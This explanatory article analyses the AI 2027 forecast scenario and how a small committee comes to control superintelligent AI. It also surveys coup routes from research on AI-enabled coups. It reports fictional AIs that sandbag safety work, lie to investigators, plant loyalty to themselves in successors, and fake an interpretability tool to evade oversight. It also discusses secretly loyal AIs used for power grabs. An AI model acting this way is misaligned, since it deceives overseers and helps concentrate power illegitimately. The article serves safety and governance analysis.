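# Power concentration in the AI 2027 scenario and its influence on AI safety debate

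## What is AI 2027, and what does it mean for AI to concentrate power?

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published online on 3 April 2025, is a forecast, written as a story, of how superhuman AI might arrive. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025, as its AI systems first help with AI research and then take it over. By the end of 2027 the systems are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings, one in which AIs end up in control of the world and one in which a small group of people does.

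### Authors and method

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit research group that says it gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until 2024. When he left, he turned down an agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, which cost him equity worth millions of dollars, according to his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. His co-authors on AI 2027 were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material in a livelier style.

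The scenario is a sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that Kokotajlo published in 2021. He got many things wrong, but he foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason by writing out intermediate steps, all more than a year before ChatGPT. OpenAI hired him a year after the forecast appeared, according to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo had meant to continue the forecast past 2026 but "chickened out", as he put it in his launch note for *AI 2027*.

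The team wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and then adding what seemed most likely to follow, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are war games in which players take the parts of the main actors, and on comments from more than 100 people. They finished the catastrophic ending first, and say they had not been aiming at it. The hopeful ending was harder to write because they were steering towards a good outcome from a bad starting position. They looked for the likeliest way for humans to stay in control, given everything that had already gone wrong in the story. They do not recommend it, and they disown many of the choices their characters make in both branches. The committee that holds power in the hopeful ending is therefore part of their prediction, and they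 were not proposing it.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to work through, even if any particular detail is improbable. The detail in AI 2027 is better supported up to the end of 2026, where the forecast mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, the AIs in the story are speeding up AI research themselves, and AI 2027 warns that its forecast becomes much more uncertain. It says events in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than depicted. Nearly all of the story's material on who controls the AIs comes in this later period and rests more on war games and judgment than on existing trends.

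### Why 2027

The year in AI 2027's title was the team's modal year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across the board), meaning the single year they thought most likely. Their median, the date by which they thought the arrival as likely as not, was later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and all earlier years a combined 10%, which leaves 70% for later years and puts the median after 2027. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the team's medians between 2028 and 2035. The first version of the website explained this distinction only in a footnote, and the team moved it to the foreword in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings. Lifland says they chose the year because the scenario's timetable was close to Kokotajlo's own median when the writing began.

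The forecasts have since moved in both directions. In July 2025, changes to the team's model pushed back its median for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Most recently, in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance a little below 50%.

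### The story up to the branch

OpenBrain stands in for whichever American company leads the field, and DeepCent for its Chinese rival. OpenBrain builds AIs that are good at AI research and uses each one to build the next. In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it could without AI. Agent-2, in January 2027, triples the pace. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house, and apart from Chinese spies, only about 200 of its own people and 50 government officials know what the model can do. In February, China steals the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI, and the theft strengthens the feeling in Washington that an arms race is under way. By March, Agent-3 writes code better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it at once. By September, a single copy of Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any person,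 and 300,000 copies together make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, while the human staff can barely follow what the company is doing.

Agent-4 then comes under suspicion. Agent-3, whose job is to test it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research tasks, which is odd unless Agent-4 had been trying to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity, loosely comparable to an EEG scan of a brain, detect thoughts of deception and takeover when its work gives no reason for them. This isn't proof, so the safety team can argue only that Agent-4 is probably working against the company. They want to shelve it and go back to Agent-3, but DeepCent is only two months behind. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House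 tightens its hold on OpenBrain through a joint Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. That committee hears the case for and against Agent-4. The AI Futures Project notes in its plot summary that the company leaders and defence officials who make the decision stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

Here the story splits into two endings. In the Race ending, OpenBrain keeps developing its AIs, and the government deploys them throughout the military and policymaking. Once the AIs have built enough robots, they release a bioweapon that kills everyone. In the Slowdown ending, the United States combines its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers, returns to a design whose reasoning humans can read, and builds a superintelligence that serves the Oversight Committee.

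### Misaligned AIs and obedient ones

The problem with Agent-4 concerns its Spec, short for model specification, which is the written document that sets out what goals and rules an AI should follow and whose orders it should obey. Among real companies, OpenAI also uses the name Spec, and Anthropic calls its own document a constitution. In the story, Agent-1's Spec combines a few broad aims, such as helping the user and not breaking the law, with a long list of specific dos and don'ts. Engineers cannot program these into the AI directly. They train a very large neural network on the document and infer from its behaviour whether the training worked. This inference is weak because an AI that has absorbed the Spec and an AI that follows it for now, because doing so serves some other goal, may behave identically in every test the company runs.

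An AI is misaligned when its goals are not the ones its developers intended. In AI 2027, misalignment arises from training that mostly rewards success at hard tasks, with a small share aimed at honesty. In a narrow range of work, such as well-defined machine learning problems, graders can check whether the AI told the truth. Elsewhere they can reward only what looks true, so an AI that is good at looking honest scores as well as one that is honest, and sometimes better. This training makes Agent-3 flatter people and cover up its failures, but Agent-3 does not plot against anyone. Agent-4 gets a longer and more intense version of the same training. Its copies collectively develop goals that differ from OpenBrain's, chiefly to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and they start designing a successor that will be loyal to Agent-4.

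Kokotajlo and his colleagues present this as one hypothesis among several, and the field has no consensus about what goals such systems would acquire. The scenario also depends heavily on a technical guess that by 2027 the leading AIs will think in strings of numbers that people cannot read. They concede that if the AIs that automate research still reason in plain English that mostly reflects their actual reasoning, misalignment will be much easier to spot and the scenario becomes more hopeful.

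An AI takeover usually means that misaligned AIs, rather than any people, gain control over humanity's future, as in the Race ending. Power concentration is a different outcome, in which a very small group of people gains control that no one else can check. One route is an AI-enabled coup, where a person or small group uses AI to seize power illegitimately, whether by force or by political means. Power concentration is broader than a coup, because power can also accumulate through steps that are each lawful when someone takes them. The Oversight Committee, for instance, begins as an extension of a government contract. The AI Futures Project lists the two dangers separately in its takeaways from the scenario. One entry concerns AIs that develop hostile goals of their own. The next concerns an individual or small group with total control over superintelligent AIs, who could use them to keep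 power without having to obey the law or answer to the public or even their former allies.

Solving the first problem would not solve the second, because an aligned AI does what the Spec says, and somebody writes the Spec. Suppose OpenBrain solves alignment completely, so that its superintelligence follows the Spec exactly. A majority of the Oversight Committee then orders the AI to break into the private messages of a senator who wants the committee dissolved, and to find something that will end her career. The AI would refuse if the Spec told it to obey the law and reject illegal orders from anyone, including OpenBrain's own leaders, but if the Spec told it to obey the committee, it would do the job very well and tell no one. The AI would be aligned in both cases, because the only difference is one line of the Spec, and no advance in alignment research determines which line the company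 will choose.

Success at alignment makes one of the dangers worse. A would-be ruler needs an AI that reliably obeys, since one that lies and follows its own plans is of little use, and the purpose of alignment work is to produce reliable AIs. When Alexander introduced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten on the day it was published, he wrote that if alignment succeeds, power concentrates by default. The Slowdown ending illustrates this. Its AI does what a handful of executives and officials want, so the good that follows depends on how those few people decide to behave.

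This raises two questions. The first is what *AI 2027* claimed about people, as opposed to AIs, gaining power that nobody can check, and how well that claim holds up. The second is how much the scenario influenced the AI safety debate. It reached a large audience, which included Vice President JD Vance according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and concern about AI-enabled coups has since grown among people who used to worry mainly about misalignment. Whether *AI 2027* had much to do with that change is harder to establish than its fame suggests.

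## How does a small committee come to control the AIs in the story?

The Oversight Committee gains control of OpenBrain's AIs through about a year of smaller decisions, most of them made for ordinary reasons. OpenBrain keeps a model in-house because releasing it looks dangerous. The government tightens security because China has stolen a model. The White House then demands a share in running OpenBrain, partly because it thinks the company has grown too powerful. By January 2028, without anyone staging a coup, ten to twenty people command an AI that is better at AI research than any human and does what they tell it.

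### The secret circle

The committee grows out of a contract under which the Department of Defense starts hiring OpenBrain directly for cyber work, data analysis and research in late 2026. OpenBrain announces the deal but says little about it. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify in their notes that this is an Other Transaction Authority agreement, a flexible federal contract outside the usual procurement rules, though they chose it for concreteness and have little confidence in the detail. The form matters more than they suggest, because officials can amend a contract without asking Congress. The White House amends this one to tighten security at OpenBrain and later to get seats in the company's management.

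OpenBrain's secrecy begins with Agent-2, in January 2027. The company's safety team finds that if the model escaped and wanted to survive, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing Agent-2, although its leaders mainly want to use the model for their own research. Safety researchers had warned for years that a company might automate AI research in secret and leave everyone else unable to follow. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that OpenBrain twists this argument by using the model's dangerous capability to justify telling the public nothing.

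In Kokotajlo and Lifland's list, 200 company staff and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do. The staff include 10 executives, 140 people who make the AIs more capable, 25 in security and monitoring, 15 who assess dangerous capabilities and 10 in alignment. The officials come from the White House (15), the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the federal cybersecurity agency (10 each), and the US AI Safety Institute (5). All 50 officials work for the executive branch, so the list includes no members of Congress or judges.

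*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) names three things that raise the risk of a coup: exclusive access to powerful AI, AIs that are loyal to an institution's leaders, and AIs with secret loyalties. OpenBrain's leaders have exclusive access by January 2027, though no one plotted to get it.

Congress and the courts could in principle step in, but AI 2027 describes both, in a single footnote, as too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. That leaves the executive branch as the only body that can stop OpenBrain, so in February the company shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute. OpenBrain also hopes that a friendly White House will cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps hold back competitors.

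Only one footnote supports the claim that Congress is too slow to intervene, though the rest of the story depends on it. The pace of research in the story makes the claim somewhat more plausible. By September the AIs make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so if a Senate committee took four weeks to arrange a hearing, its questions would be about systems four years' worth of progress behind. This explains why legislators can't keep up with the research, but not why they couldn't pass a short law ordering a halt. By October many of them, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. Yet in the Slowdown ending Congress passes some payments for displaced workers but no law that binds OpenBrain.

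China's theft of Agent-2, also in February, draws the government further into OpenBrain. The President has just declined to nationalise the company, on the advice of tech industry leaders who warn that doing so would destroy what makes it valuable. After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Research outside the scenario supports this part of the story. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) argues that private companies may be unable to secure very powerful AIs, and cites a RAND Corporation report that found it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without government help. A company that wants to protect its weights therefore has good reason to let officials in, and those officials then learn what the company can do.

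In May the contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. The company sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathisers, who it fears might turn whistleblower. Losing these people slows the project only somewhat because AIs already do so much of the work. The purge partly fails as a security measure, since one spy remains until the government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees in August, and a whistleblower still leaks the memo on Agent-4 in October. But it removes some of the people most likely to object to what the company does next.

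Foreign governments know even less. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it had defined deployment as release to outside users. The agreement therefore doesn't cover models that OpenBrain uses only in-house, and the British government remains unaware of them.

### Three worries in the White House

After the memo leaks in October 2027, the White House has three worries. The first is that the AIs may be misaligned, as the memo argues. The second is public anger over more ordinary problems such as job losses. AIs now do a quarter of the remote work that existed in 2024, and one in five Americans calls AI the country's most important problem. The third is that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and may have aims that differ from those of the United States.

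Officials respond to all three by amending the defence contract to create the Oversight Committee. They consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but back off after intense protests from employees, who evidently still have some leverage even though AIs do nearly all the research. Officials then tell the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established the oversight the company needed.

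The committee is therefore set up partly out of fear of concentrated power, which it later holds itself. The pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, thinks a company leader is unlikely to take control of humanity's future alone, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. In AI 2027, the White House does see this happening, and it responds by taking a share in running the company instead of asking Congress for an independent regulator or publishing what OpenBrain's models can do. This is close to one of the two routes that nonplus considers most likely, in which a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company.

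### The 6–4 vote

The new committee's first big decision is whether to stop using Agent-4. The worried researchers tell its members that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover if they keep trusting it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while OpenBrain carries on at almost full speed.

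In the Slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, because of public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. One changed vote would have produced a 5–5 tie. The AI Futures Project gives no rule for breaking a tie, but Agent-4 is already running when the members vote, so a tied committee would probably have left it running. Two changed votes produce the Race ending, in which the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The team needed a point from which either ending could plausibly follow, and a close vote supplies one, so the margin shouldn't be read as an estimate of the odds. Still, two people could change such a large decision only because the committee was so small.

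OpenBrain has to relax its secrecy before the slowdown can work. It first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, which forces half a million of them to send each other messages in English. Five months after pushing out its own staff who sympathised with AI safety, it then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, quintupling its alignment expertise. The enlarged team questions isolated copies of Agent-4 about their earlier research and catches them telling contradictory lies. This finally gives OpenBrain's leadership what it considers enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

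### The November merger

As a precaution, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, a more transparent but weaker model. Agent-4 could speed up AI research by a factor of 70, while Safer-1 speeds it up by a factor of 20. DeepCent is catching up, so OpenBrain needs another advantage to make up for its weaker AI. Since August, the White House has had a plan to provide one by taking computing power from the other American companies and giving it to OpenBrain.

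The President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets him direct private industry in the name of national defence. In November he effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises the company's share of the world's AI-relevant computing power from 20% to 50%. American companies together have about 70%, but the 20% that OpenBrain doesn't get is in small clusters, tied up in critical uses or too hard to secure. OpenBrain's advantage over DeepCent, which has 10%, grows from 2:1 to 5:1.

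It is unclear whether a president could use the Defense Production Act this way. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* lists the act among the more promising existing powers a government could use to oversee AI without new legislation, but oversight is a much milder use of it than closing five companies' main projects and selling their hardware to a competitor. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge in their notes that the plan would be a huge political and legal nightmare if the rival chief executives resisted. Their solution is for the government to buy the executives off.

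In July these rivals were lobbying for rules to slow OpenBrain down. By November they mainly want to keep some of their power, and they trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does. They agree to file no lawsuits and to accept nominal payments for their computing power. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new leadership structure, in which the chief executives and a group of government officials share power and the President oversees them. The rivals who have thought less about superintelligence come away with titles and powers that will matter less in a few months, when the AIs are smarter.

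The deal also removes the people best placed to object. The companies with the strongest legal case against the merger have agreed not to sue, and their engineers, who understood the technology well enough to challenge OpenBrain's account of it, now work for OpenBrain.

The merger makes up for OpenBrain's months of caution and restores its lead. By February 2028 its AI speeds up research 200 times, compared with 150 for DeepCent's. This is a reason to support the merger if the only alternatives are to race or to let China win. AI Futures Project has since proposed another option. In its plan *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

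### The committee's rules

When the merged group takes over, the Spec is vague about whose orders come first, but it seems to imply a chain of command that ends with OpenBrain's leadership. The members distrust each other. As Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine their thinking, a chief executive might persuade himself that the President is about to make the AIs loyal to him personally, and that somebody has to act before he does. The President might reflect that nobody voted for the chief executive. A few members fantasise about taking over the world. Some who could act have scruples, and others worry that their allies or the AIs would betray them. Safer-1's readable reasoning would also make a secret loyalty much harder to hide. For now the ambitious ones wait, and in November 2027 the committee adopts formal rules:

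- The committee has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and its former rivals, and five to ten government officials, including the President.
- Any change to the Spec requires sign-off from the full committee.
- An order that the committee has formally approved outranks an order from an individual project leader, and a project leader's order outranks one from anybody else in the project.
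- The AIs should not help with any unapproved attempt to change the goals of future AIs.
- All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every interaction with the models. Consumers' conversations are exempt for the sake of privacy, but consumers don't have access to the most powerful models anyway.

Two of these rules work through the Spec, so they work only to the extent that the AI obeys it. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it behaves because people can read its thoughts. Its successor, Safer-2, arrives in January 2028, after hundreds of alignment researchers join the project and find a training method that instils the intended goals. The committee then has an aligned AI that respects the ranking of orders.

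The AI Futures Project never states how many votes the committee needs to approve an order. The committee seems to have made the October decision by simple majority. In September 2028, "enough" members vote to keep that year's election fair, which implies an unspecified threshold. Changes to the Spec need sign-off from the full committee, which might mean that every member has to agree or only that the whole committee has to vote. The scenario gives no rule for appointing or removing members. The President also seems to partly outrank the committee, since in February 2028 he consults it about strategy towards China and then decides himself.

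The balance between the two groups is also unclear. With five to ten executives and five to ten officials, the committee could be evenly split, or one group could outnumber the other by as many as ten to five and win every simple-majority vote on its own. If the officials held that majority, most of them would presumably owe their jobs to the President.

### What the rules prevent and what they allow

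Suppose the committee has 14 members, and one, a chief executive, wants the next model to take orders from him alone. He can't tell the current AI to build it that way, because the Spec forbids it to help with an unapproved change to a successor's goals. If he asks the AI to find him a loophole, the other 13 members can read the conversation. If he gives his own team an order that works against the other members, they can approve a contrary order that outranks his. A President who wanted private advice on outmanoeuvring the executives would face the same obstacles.

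Even here the protection has a weakness, because the logs only help if somebody reads them. By February 2028, 400,000 copies of the AI are thinking at 75 times human speed. No human staff could read everything they produce, so the committee members would have to rely on their AI assistants to search the logs. If someone had planted a secret loyalty in the AIs, those same AIs might be the ones checking for it.

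Suppose that Congress demands control of the AIs, and eight of the 14 members want to refuse and use the AIs to enforce the refusal. If a simple majority can approve an order, theirs overrides anything the other six tell the AIs to do. The six can follow every step in the logs but cannot stop it from inside. If the plan requires a change to the Spec and sign-off means unanimous approval, any one of the six could block it. But if the majority can also expel members, the eight could remove the six and then sign off unanimously. In an appendix, the AI Futures Project expects that ambitious members could purge or overrule objectors, or offer them smaller concessions.

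The outvoted members' best option is to take what they have read in the logs to the press or Congress. Open logs therefore give outsiders some indirect protection, but only if at least one of the 14 members is willing to talk. No judge, legislator or ordinary citizen can read the logs or veto an order. In March 2028 the members ask themselves whether there should be safeguards against the committee becoming too power-hungry, but they mostly try to avoid answering. When voters ask the Vice President in September 2028 who controls the AIs, he gives no details and describes the committee as a group of national security experts and technocrats.

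### The Race ending

In the Race ending, the AI gains the control that the committee has in the Slowdown ending. After the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, OpenBrain edits the Spec and does a little retraining, and the warning signs go away. The worried researchers have nobody left to appeal to. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

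A handful of people still make the decisions in this branch, although there is no merger, so Agent-5 needs only the committee's trust and doesn't have to convince Congress or the public of anything. It learns from the company's internal messages what evidence would make the members slow or stop development, and it keeps such evidence from appearing. It also builds a fake tool for reading AI thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The members are delighted with its work and give it more autonomy. When China's leader, frightened by the case for misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, most Americans want to negotiate. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees.

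The AI Futures Project argues that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is plausible because the committee is small and already believes that the AI is probably safe and that China must not win. A larger, more open body might have made the same mistake, since it would still have depended on evidence that Agent-5 prepared, but it would have included more people with a motive to check that evidence. In the Slowdown ending, outside researchers help expose Agent-4 within weeks of their arrival.

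In 2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that this kind of relationship is a real prospect. If companies automate AI research, he said, the humans will resemble the board of directors of a company whose employees are all AIs, and will rely on AI-written explanations to understand what is going on. The board keeps its legal authority but can no longer tell whether the company is being honest with it.

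The committee in the Slowdown ending isn't much better able to judge whether its AIs are aligned. By April 2028 the AIs are superintelligent, the human alignment researchers can't keep up, and AIs have written most of the safety case and the tests. The committee stays in control because the earlier alignment work happened to succeed. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland draw a parallel between the two endings using C. S. Lewis's term "Conditioners", from *The Abolition of Man*, for people with the power to shape all later generations however they please. The Conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart in the Race ending, and the Oversight Committee in the Slowdown ending.

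## Which routes to seizing power does the scenario describe?

In November 2027, just before the committee adopts its rules, the AI Futures Project interrupts the story with a passage headed "Power grabs", which explains how somebody could take over the world. That person could first gain control of the AIs, either by openly using an official position or by giving the AIs a secret loyalty, and then use them to take over a country by military force or political manoeuvre. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson and colleagues for the research organisation Forethought, covers these routes at much greater length and supplies many of the reasons that the passage leaves out.

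### A military coup

A military coup is the easiest route to imagine. People in the story expect armies of AI-controlled drones and robots soon, because of the arms race with China and the speed of AI-driven weapons research. As long as human soldiers are the strongest force in a country, a coup fails if enough of them refuse to fight for it. Once robots could defeat them, whoever commanded the robots would have the power to compel by force. OpenBrain's AIs or their direct successors will design and pilot these machines, so if the AIs are loyal to one person, the army will be too.

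Nobody on the committee could do this in November 2027, because the military hasn't yet deployed the robots. A coup might not need many of them. Davidson and colleagues point out that small forces have carried out successful coups. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew the president in the 1960s, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These coups worked because the rest of the army stood aside, whether from confusion, fear of bloodshed or a belief that the coup had support. These cases are a weak guide to the United States, since coups have been rare in mature democracies. But a robot has no attachment to democracy unless it is trained to act as if it did, so a partly automated army would have fewer members likely to refuse.

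The report also describes two military routes that don't appear in the passage. Someone whose AIs were far better at hacking than anyone else's could break into many of the army's autonomous weapons at once, disable some and use the rest. Someone could also build a new force. Private armies have always been slow to raise and hard to hide because they need many people, but AIs and automated factories could build one in months, with no human workers to raise the alarm. In the report's illustration, a company openly builds a huge base of general-purpose factories. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the factories to start making weapons. This route would work even in a country that kept its army entirely human.

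### Political manoeuvre

The political route begins when the leader of an institution replaces subordinates with AIs that are completely loyal to him. If the law requires a human in some post, he appoints the most loyal person he can find and tells that person to follow the AI's recommendations. The AI Futures Project notes that if a President did this, the whole executive branch, not just the cabinet, would be working for his political agenda.

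The leader could then use superintelligent advice against people outside the institution. The AIs would tell him which alliances to form, how to campaign, and how to come out slightly ahead in each deal. The advice wouldn't have to be brilliant, since small gains add up if rivals don't have equally good advisers. He could keep the best AIs from his competitors, or let them use AIs that secretly work for him. Suppose a senator asks such an AI whether to force a vote on the President's powers now or in a month. The AI gives her sensible-looking reasons to wait, so she waits, and during that month two of her allies change sides.

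At the end of this process the country might still look like a democracy, with AIs faking the elections or influencing voters so effectively that they don't need to fake them. The leader could also use the power he had gained to prepare a military coup.

Similar political takeovers already happen without AI. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and say that coups have since become less common. The growing worry is backsliding, in which a head of state removes the checks on his power from within the system, as happened in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland. AI would make takeovers easier, but how much easier is uncertain, and the report concedes that AIs may not have a large advantage over people in persuasion and political strategy. Replacing officials with obedient AIs doesn't depend on that advantage, because the AIs only have to follow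 every order and do the officials' jobs adequately.

### Why a dictator would no longer need supporters

In the Growth Lab talk *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita explains the theory of leaders' survival that he developed with Alastair Smith and others. Every leader depends on a "winning coalition", the people whose support he needs to stay in office. Rivals are always trying to win them over, so the leader has to reward them enough that they wouldn't do better by defecting. He can keep a small coalition loyal with private rewards, such as opportunities for corruption. Bribing a large one costs too much, so he spends more on things that benefit everybody. People outside the coalition therefore live better when it is large.

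Loyal AIs could reduce the coalition almost to nothing. If a dictator depends on 500 generals, police chiefs and senior officials, he has to pay to keep them loyal, because each of them can refuse an order or listen to a rival's offer. If he replaces all 500 with AIs that cannot be bribed, he no longer has to pay them, and by the theory's logic he can do whatever he likes with the country's revenue. The AI Futures Project expects him to replace even the loyalists who helped him to power, after which "only the dictator's whims would matter".

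Ordinary people would lose their leverage too. Strikes and civil disobedience work because a ruler needs people to run the economy, so Davidson and colleagues think these tactics might achieve little once AIs do that work. The dictator's death might not help either. Bueno de Mesquita says that regimes often liberalise when the leader is believed to be dying, because he can no longer promise his supporters future payments. AIs don't need such promises, and Davidson and colleagues warn that they could go on pursuing a ruler's goals far into the future.

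*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the AIs they use in-house, also contrasts traditional coups, which need many conspirators, with an AI-enabled coup that a small group could carry out. But *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which studies how AI could undermine civilian control of the state, gives a reason to doubt that the ruler would be fully independent. Rulers have always needed and feared the institutions that use force for them. AI increases what a state can do, but it makes the ruler dependent on the AIs and the companies that provide them. A President with a robot army would still need somebody to maintain its software, and an engineer who could change that software would have some of the leverage that generals have today. The head of an AI company would have less of this problem than a President, at least if his AIs were really loyal to him.

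### Open control and secret loyalty

Someone could claim that their official position gives them the right to command the AIs. The President, for example, could argue that military AIs should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. If the developers had rushed the AIs into service and trained them thoroughly to follow orders but only weakly to follow the law, the AIs might carry out any order that wasn't flagrantly illegal. The President could then invent a pretext to make a coup look less illegal.

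Davidson and colleagues call this kind of allegiance a singular loyalty. It could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of their examples, the military rushes to buy robots because tensions with a rival power are rising. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots' behaviour in a crisis will then depend on this ambiguity.

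An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve everyone it should while working for one person or a small group. Davidson and colleagues think the hidden beneficiary would most likely be an executive of a leading AI company, though it could also be an official, a senior employee or a foreign government. Such an AI would be more dangerous than one with a planted trigger that makes it misbehave in a few preset situations, because it would look after its master's interests even in situations the master had never foreseen. When their report came out, researchers had already trained AIs to conceal their intentions in experiments, but the deception was crude and easy to discover, and giving a prominent AI a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would have been very difficult. Davidson and colleagues expect this to become easier once AIs do the research, because few people will be following the work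 and each generation of AIs could pass its loyalty on to the next.

Either kind of control could support either kind of takeover:

| | Military coup | Political manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| **Open use of office** | A President commands the military AIs and orders them to close Congress on a legal pretext. | A President fills the government with AIs that put his instructions ahead of their agencies' duties. |
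| **Secret loyalty** | Robots that passed all the army's tests obey the head of the company whose AIs designed them. | AIs that advise every party quietly favour one politician. |

If the Spec openly tells OpenBrain's AIs to obey the chief executive, he can also order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. The AI Futures Project thinks this would probably be legal, in which case training the AIs to follow the law wouldn't stop it. It compares this to an executive changing the hiring process so that only loyalists get in, except that AIs could be more reliably loyal than any human. The change could also happen on a server where few or no people fully understood what was going on.

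Secretly loyal AIs would weaken the check that makes open control look fairly safe, which is that others can take it away. Suppose the chief executive has open control in March, the AIs built in April are secretly loyal to him, and the board fires him in June. He would lose his job but keep most of his power. A rule against abusing the position would come too late unless it also stopped him from using the current AIs to shape their successors. In the scenario, the committee adopts such a rule in November.

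Secret loyalty closely resembles Agent-4's attempt in the story to design a successor that will serve Agent-4, except that a person would have put the hidden goal there on purpose. Methods for finding hidden goals should therefore help against both dangers. Someone plotting a coup also has to worry that his own AI is deceiving him. If OpenBrain's chief executive had asked Agent-4 in September to make its successor loyal to him, Agent-4 would presumably have agreed and then made the successor loyal to Agent-4 instead. Davidson and colleagues expect that a coup using deceptively misaligned AIs could succeed for a while, until the AIs took power from the person who had launched it.

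### How the three risk factors appear in the story

Davidson and colleagues' report names three risk factors: singular loyalties, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to AIs that are good at the things a coup requires, such as weapons design, hacking and strategy. In the "Power grabs" passage, exclusive access is mostly a way to keep good advice from political competitors. The report gives it a much larger role, because it makes the other two easier to achieve. A President with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal AIs into the army, and a company head with the best AI researchers could give a model a secret loyalty that no outside expert could detect.

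In the story, exclusive access is fully present as a risk factor, and the November merger increases OpenBrain's share of it. Singular loyalty is a danger by then because the Spec's chain of command is vague, while committee members only fear or fantasise about secret loyalty. Nobody has yet tried to seize power.

The report's own fictional story combines all three. The US government puts frontier AI development into a single project under Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will weaponise his technology, and his AI adviser suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. The military buys those systems. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. His project closely resembles the merged OpenBrain, but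 has one leader instead of a committee. Davidson and colleagues advise governments not to centralise AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

Exclusive access is also where the real world has differed most from *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, whereas OpenBrain dominates in the original story. In the newer scenario, OpenBrain has two strong rivals only a month behind.

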